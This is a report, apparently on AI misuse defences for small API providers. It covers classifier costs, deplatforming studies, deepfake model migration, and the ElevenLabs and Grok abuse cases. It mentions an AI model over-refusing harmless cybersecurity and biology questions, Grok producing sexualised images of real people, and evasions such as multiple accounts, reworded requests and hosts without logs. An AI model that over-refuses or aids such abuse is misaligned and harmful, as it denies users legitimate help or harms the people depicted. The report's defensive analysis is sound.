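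Shieldstral scores how likely content is to break a rule written as a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, whereas most earlier classifiers sorted content into fixed categories. A company that discovers a new kind of fraud can write a rule against it the same day, without retraining the classifier. This weakens one of the arguments for waiting, since a first guess about abuse costs much less when the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

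Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral, so a company that uses it pays for the hardware. Mistral does host another classifier, Moderation 2, which it lists as free but which screens only text. A company that uses a hosted service has to send its customers' text to another firm, which may break its privacy promises to them.

Ofcom recommends that even some small, high-risk services check images against shared lists of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A company that lets customers edit photographs can check their uploads this way and catch an abuser who starts from a known image, though the lists don't catch newly generated images.

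Free tools still make mistakes. gmagazine's *Mistral AI Releases Shieldstral 1.0 3B* gives Shieldstral an F1 score of 84.9% on text and 83.8% on text with images. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall (R) is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Suppose both are 84.9% in a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. The classifier catches 849 harmful items, misses 151, and wrongly flags 151 harmless ones.

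Real traffic contains far less abuse than a test set. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests contain 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 85. At the error rate in the test, it would also flag about 15,000 harmless requests. The real error rate should be much lower, because researchers often choose test items that are harder to judge than everyday requests. But even if the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests, it will flag about 1,000 of them for every 85 harmful ones it catches. A company that blocks every flagged request will therefore mostly block honest customers. It does better to block only the requests with the highest scores and have somebody review the other flagged ones.

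gmagazine also lists Shieldstral's weak spots as less widely used languages, disguised text and long documents. Abusers can exploit the last two on purpose. The first would have mattered in Myanmar, where Facebook's software failed with Burmese.

Checking each exchange once with Shieldstral adds little computing. The computing a model needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses times the amount of text it processes. Suppose a company's main model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500. Shieldstral would read those 1,500 tokens and perhaps 200 more for the rule, with a tenth of the parameters, which adds about 11%. Asking five separate questions about every exchange would add more than 50%, so a company has a reason to combine its rules. These are upper estimates, because writing text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it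 and Shieldstral writes almost nothing.

Some small providers need such a tool more than others, because they run a model that somebody else trained. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was set. A company that rents servers and sells access to a model like this can't rely on the model to refuse, so its own screening may be the only safeguard against harmful answers.

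### A budget for a 20-person API company

The following budget is for an invented company that sells access to a language model. Every figure is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to replace:

- Each of the 20 employees costs $150,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, so the payroll is $250,000 a month.
- Customers send 100,000 requests a day.
- The company sets its classifier to flag one request in 1,000, and a person takes one minute to check each flag.
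- A suitable graphics processor rents for $1 an hour. One can handle the traffic, and the company keeps a second running in case the first fails.

| Item | Work or purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Once** | | |
| Rules of use, complaint form, exercise with invented requests | 2 weeks of one person's time | $5,800 |
| Searchable records, account closure, payment card at sign-up | 5 weeks | $14,400 |
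| Installing and adjusting the classifier | 3 weeks | $8,700 |
| Outside legal advice | Fixed fee | $5,000 |
| **Every month** | | |
| Checking flags, reading random requests, answering complaints and appeals | Half of one person's time | $6,250 |
| Maintaining the tools | One day a week | $2,500 |
| Somebody on call to close accounts at night | Extra pay, shared among staff | $1,000 |
| Two graphics processors | 730 hours each | $1,460 |

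The monthly items cost about $11,200, or 4.5% of payroll, and the first year costs about $168,000 in total. The ten weeks of initial work equal two and a half days for the entire company. Zoom, by comparison, stopped adding features for 90 days.

Computing is a small part of the cost, which depends much more on how many requests the classifier flags. If it flagged one request in 100 instead of one in 1,000, checking the flags would take about 117 hours a week instead of 12, and the company would need about three full-time reviewers. The extra reviewers would cost about $33,000 a month, more than 20 times as much as the processors. Growth also increases the number of flags, so a company whose traffic doubles every month soon has to review accounts instead of single requests, treating a spammer who triggers 500 flags as one case.

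The budget also leaves out revenue from customers whom the defences drive away. Suppose 500 honest customers a month would sign up and pay an average of $40 a month each, and requiring a card puts off one in ten. The company then loses 50 new customers every month. If all of them would have stayed through the year, the lost revenue comes to $156,000, almost as much as the budget's total. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but a random trial of the card check would measure the real rate.

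It also leaves out specialist testing before release and proper night cover, which takes about five people if someone has to be awake and at work at all hours.

A start-up with $55,000 a month would spend a fifth of its money on these running costs, which is hard to justify before it has many users. It could leave out the classifier and night cover but keep the rules, complaint form, records and about four hours a week for reading complaints and randomly chosen requests. At the same salaries, those four hours cost about $1,250 a month.

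## Whether abuse moves elsewhere when one company blocks it

Even four hours a week spent preventing abuse is a waste of a small company's time if the people it blocks do the same harm with another product. This is one of the better arguments for waiting. Somebody who wants a fake nude or a convincing scam letter doesn't care whose model makes it. Open-weight models that will make it are already on people's computers, and nobody can recall them. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that companies even use their models' lack of refusals as a selling point. Someone blocked by one company can therefore find a replacement within minutes.

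The company's filters also block some harmless requests, and the customers who made them can leave for the unrestricted rival too. According to Wright, many customers complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 model refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic can survive such complaints more easily than a start-up with a few months' cash. Blocking could even make matters worse if it drives fraudsters from a careful provider, which can spot them in its logs and tell the police, to a careless one that may keep no logs.

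The argument depends on two quantities. Suppose a company blocks N abusers. Let m be the share of them who move to another product, and h the harm each does there, where 1 means as much as before. Then, counting in units of the harm one abuser used to do:

harm prevented = N × (1 − m × h)

If the company blocks 1,000 abusers who each do one unit of harm, and 70% of them move elsewhere and do half as much harm, the block prevents 650 units. If 90% move and do 90% as much harm, it prevents 190. The founder's argument holds only if m × h is close to 1, where m is the share of abusers who move and h is the harm each does after moving, relative to before. If 95% moved and each did 20% more harm than before, the block would raise total harm by 14%.

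Nobody has measured m and h for a small AI company. Researchers have come closest with online forums, where they can compare what people posted before and after a ban.

### What Reddit's members did after its bans

In 2015 Reddit, a site of many thousands of forums, closed one forum where users mocked fat people and another where they posted racist abuse of Black Americans. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum. They paired each person with a user of similar forums that Reddit had left open, matching them on account age, number of posts and the votes those posts had received.

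| | Fat-shaming forum | Matched users | Racist forum | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their accounts | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

The bans drove some people away, but most stayed and went on posting about as much as their matches. To see whether they took their abuse to other forums, the researchers used software to pick the 100 most distinctive words from each closed forum. People then cut these lists to 18 and 23 words that appeared mostly as hate speech. On the shorter lists, the gap in word use between former members and their matches shrank by 91% for the fat-shaming forum and 81% for the racist one. On the longer lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%.

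Former members of the banned Reddit forums at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other forums after the first ban and in 275 after the second. Hate speech did not rise significantly in those forums as a result. Some members set up replacement forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

The fall of 80% or more overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study counted posts in the closed forums themselves, so some of the fall was bound to happen when those forums disappeared. They studied a larger ban, in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once. They counted only comments in other forums and found that some 189,000 former members used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. The most active of them wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, and there was no sign that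 they rebuilt the closed forums. This should interest a company that worries about growth, because Reddit reduced abuse without losing the users.

Both studies used only Reddit data. Di Lizia and Shevchenko infer that few people moved to other sites because former members stayed active on Reddit, but someone can be active on two sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concede that the 2015 ban may have pushed the behaviour elsewhere, and former members became much more active in a Reddit forum about Voat, a rival site.

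*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares members of two forums that Reddit closed, a fat-shaming forum and the conspiracy forum GreatAwakening. The fat-shamers who moved to Voat also joined its general forums on subjects such as gaming and technology, while the conspiracy group mostly chose other conspiracy forums. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which reviews this research, only part of each group moved, and the conspiracy group was more likely to rebuild its old social ties.

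Other people seem to have tried to leave their movements. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) reports that after Reddit closed two forums hostile to women, more of their former members began posting in a forum for people trying to leave such movements. The study found this in a subset of members and does not establish how many others lost interest.

### Two communities that moved together

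The founder's argument is most likely to hold when a whole community moves at once. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit forums that did. The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Both communities already had leaders who wanted to move, and each set up its own website.

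The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. They then measured the jump between the lines on the day of the move. The percentages below are the size of that jump relative to the daily average before the move.

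| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in posts per day | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Jump in active users per day | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Jump in newcomers per day | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| People who posted, before and after | 80,002 and 38,510 | 18,088 and 2,270 |
| All posts, before and after | 2.95 million and 2.67 million | 358,000 and 411,000 |

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the fall is measured against the average for the previous four months, and Incels had grown so fast that it was well above that average by the day of the move.

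The last row is less favourable to bans. Incels lost seven-eighths of its posters, yet those who remained wrote 15% more posts in four months than the whole forum had written on Reddit. The_Donald's total fell by only about 10%, perhaps partly because the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed brought a surge of posts. The bans clearly cut the number of people involved and the flow of new recruits. Whether they cut posting depends on whether the forums would have kept growing on Reddit.

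The people who moved were mostly the most active members. The researchers found 8,651 people who used the same name on Reddit and on The_Donald's new site. These people had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit in four months, against 37 for all members. After the move, their typical posting fell by about 43%. The researchers could match only 286 people from Incels, whose posting fell by about 31%. Moving doesn't seem to have made the core members more active, although very active people tend to slow down anyway.

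Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also used Google software to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as "leftist" for The_Donald and "feminism" for Incels. The share of these posts rated toxic rose by 42% on The_Donald's site and did not change significantly for Incels. Members of The_Donald also used these words 44% less often, so the number of toxic posts about their targets probably fell. But a smaller, angrier group on a site with no outside moderators could still do more damage than one would expect from the number of posts.

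Reddit quarantined The_Donald in June 2019, hiding it from search results and showing visitors a warning. The forum's moderators spent the next eight months building a backup site and advertising it to members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should act before a harmful community is large enough to survive on its own, which supports building defences early.

The two communities shrank partly because forum members lose their audience when they move. Someone who wants to make a fake nude needs software, not an audience, so people who misuse AI may move more easily than forum members do.

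### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Civitai is a website where people share AI models for making images, many of them small add-on files that teach a larger model to draw one particular person. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment companies and new rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

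Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting at least 50,000 models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy as many as they could. They shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. By July more than 5,000 had reappeared there, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had names such as "Test model", but people could find them by looking up the celebrity on a separate website and following a link.

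About a tenth of the files Civitai deleted had reappeared. But the archivists probably saved the most popular models first, so the share of use that moved could be much higher. The count also includes only copies the reporter could trace through the archive's website.

Hugging Face's response was reactive and slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of them but did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. A year later, most of those users still seemed to have accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

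Some accounts say that re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests. Transformer gives that figure for one model, which made sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. The five months before July 2025 began well before Civitai's ban, so the model is evidence of slow takedown, not of abuse moving between sites.

Hugging Face could have responded faster by comparing every new upload with a list of the deleted models' hashes and automatically blocking exact copies. Civitai identified each file by its hash, and two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had such a list, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Changing a file slightly would defeat the check, but the archivists would then have had to alter thousands of files and keep their search site up to date.

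By July 2026 people could use a model without downloading it. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small web pages that let visitors run a model on its servers. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine tools behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. It asked each one, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

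AI Forensics then set up an image-editing Space that recorded requests but produced no pictures. It received 1,081 requests in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or sexualise a person. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. AI Forensics found signs of output checks in only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

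These figures are consistent with people moving to tools that don't refuse them after the big companies do, but they don't prove it, because AI Forensics could not tell whether the users had tried ChatGPT first. The 73% figure also covers only one unbranded editing tool, not Hugging Face as a whole.

For a small company, the right conclusion may be the opposite of the founder's. When a larger rival blocks some kind of abuse, the people it turns away need another provider, and a small one with weak defences is an obvious choice. A developer of image models could therefore make a rival's ban one of its triggers for adding defences. For example, it could promise to have its own check working within two weeks if a large competitor stops making pictures of real people.

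### Whether extra effort deters people

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, reject the founder's position, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They accept that determined people will get around any single barrier, but argue that many abusers aren't determined. A substantial fraction of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, many with little technical skill, and they may give up if the first few tools block them.

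The main evidence cited on whether blocked abuse moves elsewhere comes from film and music piracy. Research found that legal sales rise by 11–14% when search engines remove links to pirated copies, even though anyone who searches harder can still find them. The parallel is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and so has more reason to keep looking. But every extra step also gives a teenager time to reconsider.

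The case of xAI's Grok, which Kamachee and colleagues mention only in a footnote, is better evidence. Open-weight models that could make sexual deepfakes had been available since 2022. Yet when users discovered in late December 2025 that Grok's image editor would make them, they produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Some of those people had surely used other tools before, but it is hard to believe that most had. Easy tools seem to lead to new abuse as well as draw existing abuse from other tools, so a company that removes an easy route can prevent some of it.

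Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices by prominent companies shape what later users expect. There is some evidence against this too, since people who wanted sexual images avoided a filtered version of Stable Diffusion and went back to less restricted ones.

How much it helps to make abuse harder depends on what the abuser gains. A teenager acting on impulse may stop at a refusal. A fraud gang that earns thousands of dollars a week will test ten products and pay for the one that works, so m is probably close to 1 for the gang. But h may still be below 1, because the gang loses time rebuilding its accounts and may have to use a weaker model that writes worse letters in the victim's language.

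Even a small effect can justify a cheap defence. The hypothetical 20-person company in the previous section would spend about $168,000 on defences in the first year. If they blocked 1,000 abusers and prevented 190 units of harm, each unit would cost about $880 to prevent. That would be good value if the abusers were fraudsters who each take several thousand dollars from their victims, but poor value if they were writing insulting poems.

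### What would show that total abuse falls

A company's own records can't show whether blocked abusers stopped or moved to another provider. If a provider blocks 1,000 requests for fake nudes in June and 200 in July, its logs will look the same in either case. A rise in total reports of abuse doesn't show that defences are useless either. Reports involving generative AI to the main American clearing house for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but they might have risen further without defences, and some of the rise may reflect better detection.

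The number of models is also a poor measure of harm. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained words often linked to sexual deepfakes. Many of those models may be harmless, and one popular model can cause more harm than many that nobody downloads.

Better evidence would cover all products together and include a comparison with places or people that a block didn't affect:

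- Surveys of victims, which count abuse whichever tool produced it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites one in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake image. The same question, asked every year in several countries, would show whether the total changes after a law or a large ban.
- Downloads of the same files on every host before and after a ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined deepfake models on both Civitai and Hugging Face before Civitai's ban, so researchers have a starting point.
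- A decoy like the one AI Forensics built, running continuously on several sites. If a large provider tightened its filters and requests to the decoys jumped the following week, some of its users had moved.
- A filter that a large provider introduces in some countries three months before others, with the order chosen at random. Researchers could then compare victims' reports in the two groups of countries.

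A small provider can't shift national figures, but it can check some of its own cases. Scam messages usually contain a phone number or web address. A month after closing a scammer's account, the provider can search public scam reports for it. If new victims are still reporting it, the scammer has carried on without the provider's model. If the reports have stopped, the scammer may have given up or changed contact details, so the check detects failed blocks more reliably than successful ones.

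## API providers: defences that can be added after launch

An API provider can look up a scammer's old requests because they all passed through its servers. It can therefore make up for a late start more easily than a developer that has published its weights. But it gets less help from its users than social platforms do.

| | Social platform or marketplace | API provider | Open-weight developer |
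|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can see | Posts, listings, and reports from other users | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to keep them, but often not the person typing | Download counts, and the modified versions that people share |
| What it can fix later | Posts, accounts, rules and the product itself | The model, the filters and the accounts, but not files that customers have saved | Only its next release |
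| Who makes the harmful content | Users | The company's model, when a customer asks for it | A copy of the model on somebody else's machine |

Most of what platforms learned about sign-ups also applies to API providers. Programs that open accounts in bulk leave similar traces whether a thief wants to move stolen money, as at PayPal, or use up free trial requests. Zoom's experience with report forms is also relevant, as is Airbnb's difficulty checking listings after it had accepted millions.

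Platforms also rely on people to report abuse, which works less well for an API. Often the only person who sees a model's answer is the one who asked for it, and someone who receives a fraudulent message can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's. The provider therefore has to look for abuse itself, but it can act earlier than a platform because it can block harmful text or pictures before anyone sees them.

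### One request, step by step

Suppose a fraudster wants a model to write messages that appear to come from a bank and ask customers to "confirm" their passwords. A well-defended provider applies eight defences to the request.

1. Sign-up check: the provider asks for a payment card before it opens the account. The fraudster may have a stolen one, but a bored teenager probably doesn't. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to control AI models in use, notes that identity checks are harder here than for companies renting computers to train a model, because API customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from programs.
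2. Rate limit: the provider caps how many requests an account can send. If new accounts start with a low cap, the fraudster can write only a few dozen messages before somebody has had a chance to notice.
3. Input classifier: this will catch "write a phishing email" more often than "write a polite reminder from a bank".
4. Model refusal: the main model may decline. Since banks do send such reminders, it often has no way to tell the difference.
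5. Output classifier: a second check screens the answer before the customer gets it. This matters most for pictures, where a vague request can produce a sexual image of a real person.
6. Logging: the provider stores the request, the answer, the account and the time.
7. Review: a person or a program searches the records of many requests. Two hundred messages in the name of five different banks are suspicious even if each one looks harmless.
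8. Ban: the provider closes the account and tries to recognise the fraudster's next one.

People can get around the rate limit by opening many accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examined public software that takes the free allowances of AI services and offers them through unofficial interfaces. It identified 64 affected services, and their providers were notified. Anyone using such an interface appears in the provider's logs under someone else's account, so a ban may hit the wrong person. The study recommends that providers' rules explicitly cover the pooling and resale of free allowances.

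A small team could add most of these steps quickly. The times below are rough estimates for a basic version.

| Step | Time to add | What it needs from before |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up check | Days for new customers, much longer for existing ones | Nothing for new customers |
| Rate limit | Days | Nothing |
| Input and output classifiers | Days, then weeks of adjustment | Nothing, though old requests help staff choose the settings |
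| Model refusal | Hours for a written instruction to the model, weeks for more training | Examples of bad requests |
| Logging | Days | Nothing, but it recovers no earlier requests |
| Review | Days to start, weeks before patterns appear | Logs that link requests to accounts |
| Ban | Minutes | Sign-up details, to recognise a person who comes back |

Logging is the step that a provider can't make up for later, because a company that starts logging in June has no record of what a scammer did in May.

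Reviewing logs can also catch misuse that the other checks all miss. If the input classifier, the model's refusals and the output classifier each missed 30% of harmful requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get past all three. But a request in a language that all three handle badly will probably pass every check, so the true figure would be between 2.7% and 30%. A log review that counts messages or compares payment cards doesn't depend on how well a model interprets the wording.

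It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days will have no logs to check when a bank complains after 60. Keeping every conversation for a year would expose honest customers' data in a breach, and many business customers won't accept it. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and makes those customers responsible for their own users' conduct.

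One compromise is to delete the text after a month and keep a few facts for longer, such as the account, the time, the classifier's score and a digital fingerprint of each picture. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints of ten million pictures take up 320 MB. The fingerprints have to still match after somebody resizes the picture.

### ElevenLabs and the copied voices

ElevenLabs added most of its defences after launch, while it was still small. Harrison Dupré reports in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI* that on 23 January 2023 the company announced $2 million of funding and opened a test version of its voice generator. Its Voice Lab tool could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. A week later the company acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. Users of the message board 4chan had apparently used its software to imitate Emma Watson reading from *Mein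 Kampf* and Joe Biden announcing that he was sending troops to Ukraine.

PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that ElevenLabs told the public it had always been able to trace a clip to the user who made it. But the abusers had used "free anonymous accounts", so a trace led to an account with no name attached. ElevenLabs had logs from the start but no real sign-up check, so it could close the accounts but do little about the people behind them.

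By 1 February, nine days after launch, ElevenLabs had announced further safeguards, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). It restricted voice cloning to paying customers and promised a public tool for checking whether a clip came from its software. It admitted that a paywall wouldn't always prevent abuse, but expected people to be more careful once they were less anonymous. It also suggested stricter measures, including full identity checks and manual approval of each cloning request.

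The next public test came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, identified the software. Pindrop removed the noise and silence from the recording, cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter. By then it required a credit card for cloning, so it probably had more information for tracing users than in 2023.

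The public detection tool did much worse. When Bloomberg's reporters gave it the phone recording, it put the chance that the voice was synthetic or made with ElevenLabs' software at 2%. It reported an 84% match for Pindrop's cleaned copy. A moderator in the company's support channel had said that the tool needed the original file, which people who answer a robocall never have. A provider that stores the text its customers turn into speech could more simply search its logs for the sentences in the call, because a bad phone line degrades words less than the acoustic traces of a particular program.

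ElevenLabs had about 40 employees at the time, and five of them (12.5%) worked on moderation. The earlier budget for an invented 20-person company put the share at roughly 3.5%, which is probably too low for a company whose product imitates real people. ElevenLabs' chief executive said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. But its customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months, so if the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, they produced more than a year of it.

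By late 2026 ElevenLabs had a defence at nearly every step. According to its *Safety* page, it tests its models with staged attacks before release, vets customers at sign-up, and blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices. In 2024 it had allowed clones of politicians in obvious parodies, a rule that is hard to enforce when the provider can't see where a clip will end up. The company now uses classifiers, human reviewers and a public complaint form, bans serious or persistent offenders, and refers crimes to the police. Its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, also covers people who use its voices through a reseller or another company's app, and lets customers appeal against decisions.

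This history supports adding defences after launch, with two qualifications. The company could trace clips from the beginning, an ability it could not have added later for clips already made. The fake celebrity recordings of January 2023 also stayed available to anyone who had saved them, regardless of what the company did in February.

### Grok and the first nine days

xAI is not a small developer. It makes the Grok chatbot, owns the social network X and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its case is useful because it shows how fast abuse can grow when a new feature reaches an audience that already exists.

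| Date | What happened at xAI | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Grok's photo editing launched on X | |
| 31 December | Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | Requests to undress people soared |
| 8 January 2026 | X limited Grok's public replies with images to paying users | The separate app and website still undressed people, free of charge |
| 14 January | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users | A day later, reporters could still do it |
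| Late January | | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| June | | Dozens of sexualised pictures and videos were still on Grok's own site |

The launch date comes from Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Most of the January findings come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They counted 4.4 million images by Grok on X in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images and a broader definition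 that included men and children. It estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

The best-known figure, a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour from Grok, is probably too low. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, got it by downloading Grok's image replies for one hour each day, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. Her count for 7 January was the highest in the days before the restrictions, but she may have missed busier hours. The estimate of 1.8 million over nine days averages about 8,300 an hour, which is above her peak. In a separate analysis covering a full day, Oh counted about 6,700 an hour from Grok, while the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 (Fortune, 2026).

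xAI's first restriction worked on the one route it covered. NBC News found on 9 January that the flood of sexualised images in Grok's public replies had shrunk dramatically. But the same company ran the app, the website and a separate Grok tab on X, and it left them open. When X announced the wider block on 14 January, it did not mention the standalone site, as Matthews (2026) reports. Reporters who tested Grok again after that announcement still got sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

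In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's creations for *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). Dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some showing celebrities and a member of Congress. They disappeared after WIRED asked the companies about them. Puri (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI* that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's images in November.

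A small provider without a social network or a famous chief executive can still meet a surge like this when a customer with a large audience connects an app to its model. It may also offer the same model through an API, a website and a partner's app, so the filter has to sit in front of the model itself, where every request passes. The swimsuits also suggest that blocking certain garments is a mistake, because users can easily reword their requests. A check that compares the finished picture with the original photograph could catch any edit that removes clothes from a real person.

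A simple trigger could have warned xAI on the first or second day. Grok had been posting about 35,000 images a day. If the company had committed to checking a random sample whenever the daily total passed three times that level, the average rate over the next nine days would have triggered a check in about five hours. If 41% of the images were sexualised, a sample of 20 would have contained about eight on average. Each day of delay at that rate meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women that nobody could recall. A legitimate product can also become popular overnight, so the trigger should prompt a review before any shutdown.

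OpenAI prepared more carefully for DALL-E 2, the image model it offered from April 2022. Kamachee and colleagues report that its safeguards included filtered training data, outside testing, blocks on explicit requests and celebrity names, checks on finished images and suspension of suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that the model was used on a large scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people.

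DALL-E 2 shows that a provider can have checks on both requests and pictures ready at launch, though the comparison with Grok is imperfect. DALL-E 2's pictures were not posted automatically on a social network, so outsiders could not count them as they counted Grok's. From August 2022, people who wanted sexual images could also run Stable Diffusion without any filter.

### Who guards a model that somebody else trained

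Many API companies sell access to models they did not make. The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of its users need somebody else's servers.

A single request may involve four companies. An app's developer sends the user's request to a router such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one interface. The router passes it to a company that hosts the model. The developer that trained the model and decided what it should refuse may never see the request.

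Any of these companies can easily assume that another is watching for misuse. OpenRouter doesn't store customers' requests or answers unless they opt in or something is flagged as possible child abuse material. According to ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, OpenRouter requires app developers to make sure their users obey its rules and can close the account of a developer that fails. ConductAtlas has found clauses of this type on 283 platforms. Such a clause makes the developer responsible for misuse but doesn't help detect it, and the developer may be one person who keeps no records.

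OpenRouter sorts hosts by how they treat data. Some keep nothing after processing, some may keep requests, but only to prevent abuse, and others store them for a stated period. Customers can exclude any host whose policy they dislike. A hospital has good reason to do that, but a fraudster can use the same setting to find hosts that keep no records.

A company that hosts models can still monitor how they are used and refuse to serve some of them. When customers use certain powerful models from other companies, Google Cloud keeps logs of all requests and answers for up to 30 days and uses them only to monitor for abuse. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, says people often overlook hosting services, which can enforce content rules on the models they serve. For instance, they can decline to host a model modified to undress people in images.

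Most of the technology for adding defences after launch already exists. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and found that major providers already run the basic technology for fifteen. Ansari adds that this holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and its users have only modest skills. The rating shows only that a tool is in commercial use, so the tool may still fail against a determined attacker.

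The safest assumption for a small host is that nobody else is guarding its service. The host knows least about the model's refusals, which the developer may have trained badly, as SaferAI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggested. Even if the host has promised not to store messages, it can run its own classifiers to screen requests in memory and keep only the account, the score and the time. If one account gets 300 high scores for fraud in a day, the host can act on those records.

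### What misuse reports show

The OpenAI reports already mentioned give some idea of what monitoring finds, including a scam operation in Poipet and political propaganda from Russia and Iran. Many individual requests in such cases look ordinary. A romance scammer asks for affectionate letters, and a fake journalist asks for help with an article. A provider with classifiers but no logs would therefore miss much of this abuse.

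Such reports can't show how common each abuse is, but a small provider can search its own records for the methods they describe.

It is unclear whether any small provider publishes a regular misuse report. ElevenLabs' safety page lists the company's defences but not the number of accounts it closes or complaints it receives. Civitai's transparency report for 2024 covers the site's growth, finances and operations. Kamachee and colleagues cite its figures of 446,000 add-on models trained and 600 million images and videos downloaded, but these don't measure misuse.

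One reason for this silence, according to Kamachee and colleagues, is that a company that volunteers more information than its rivals attracts more criticism. But a short report would take little work to produce. Every three months, a small provider could publish the number of accounts it closed for each kind of abuse and the median time between an account's first abusive request and its closure. The median would directly measure the provider's response time, at least for the abuse it found.

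### What can wait

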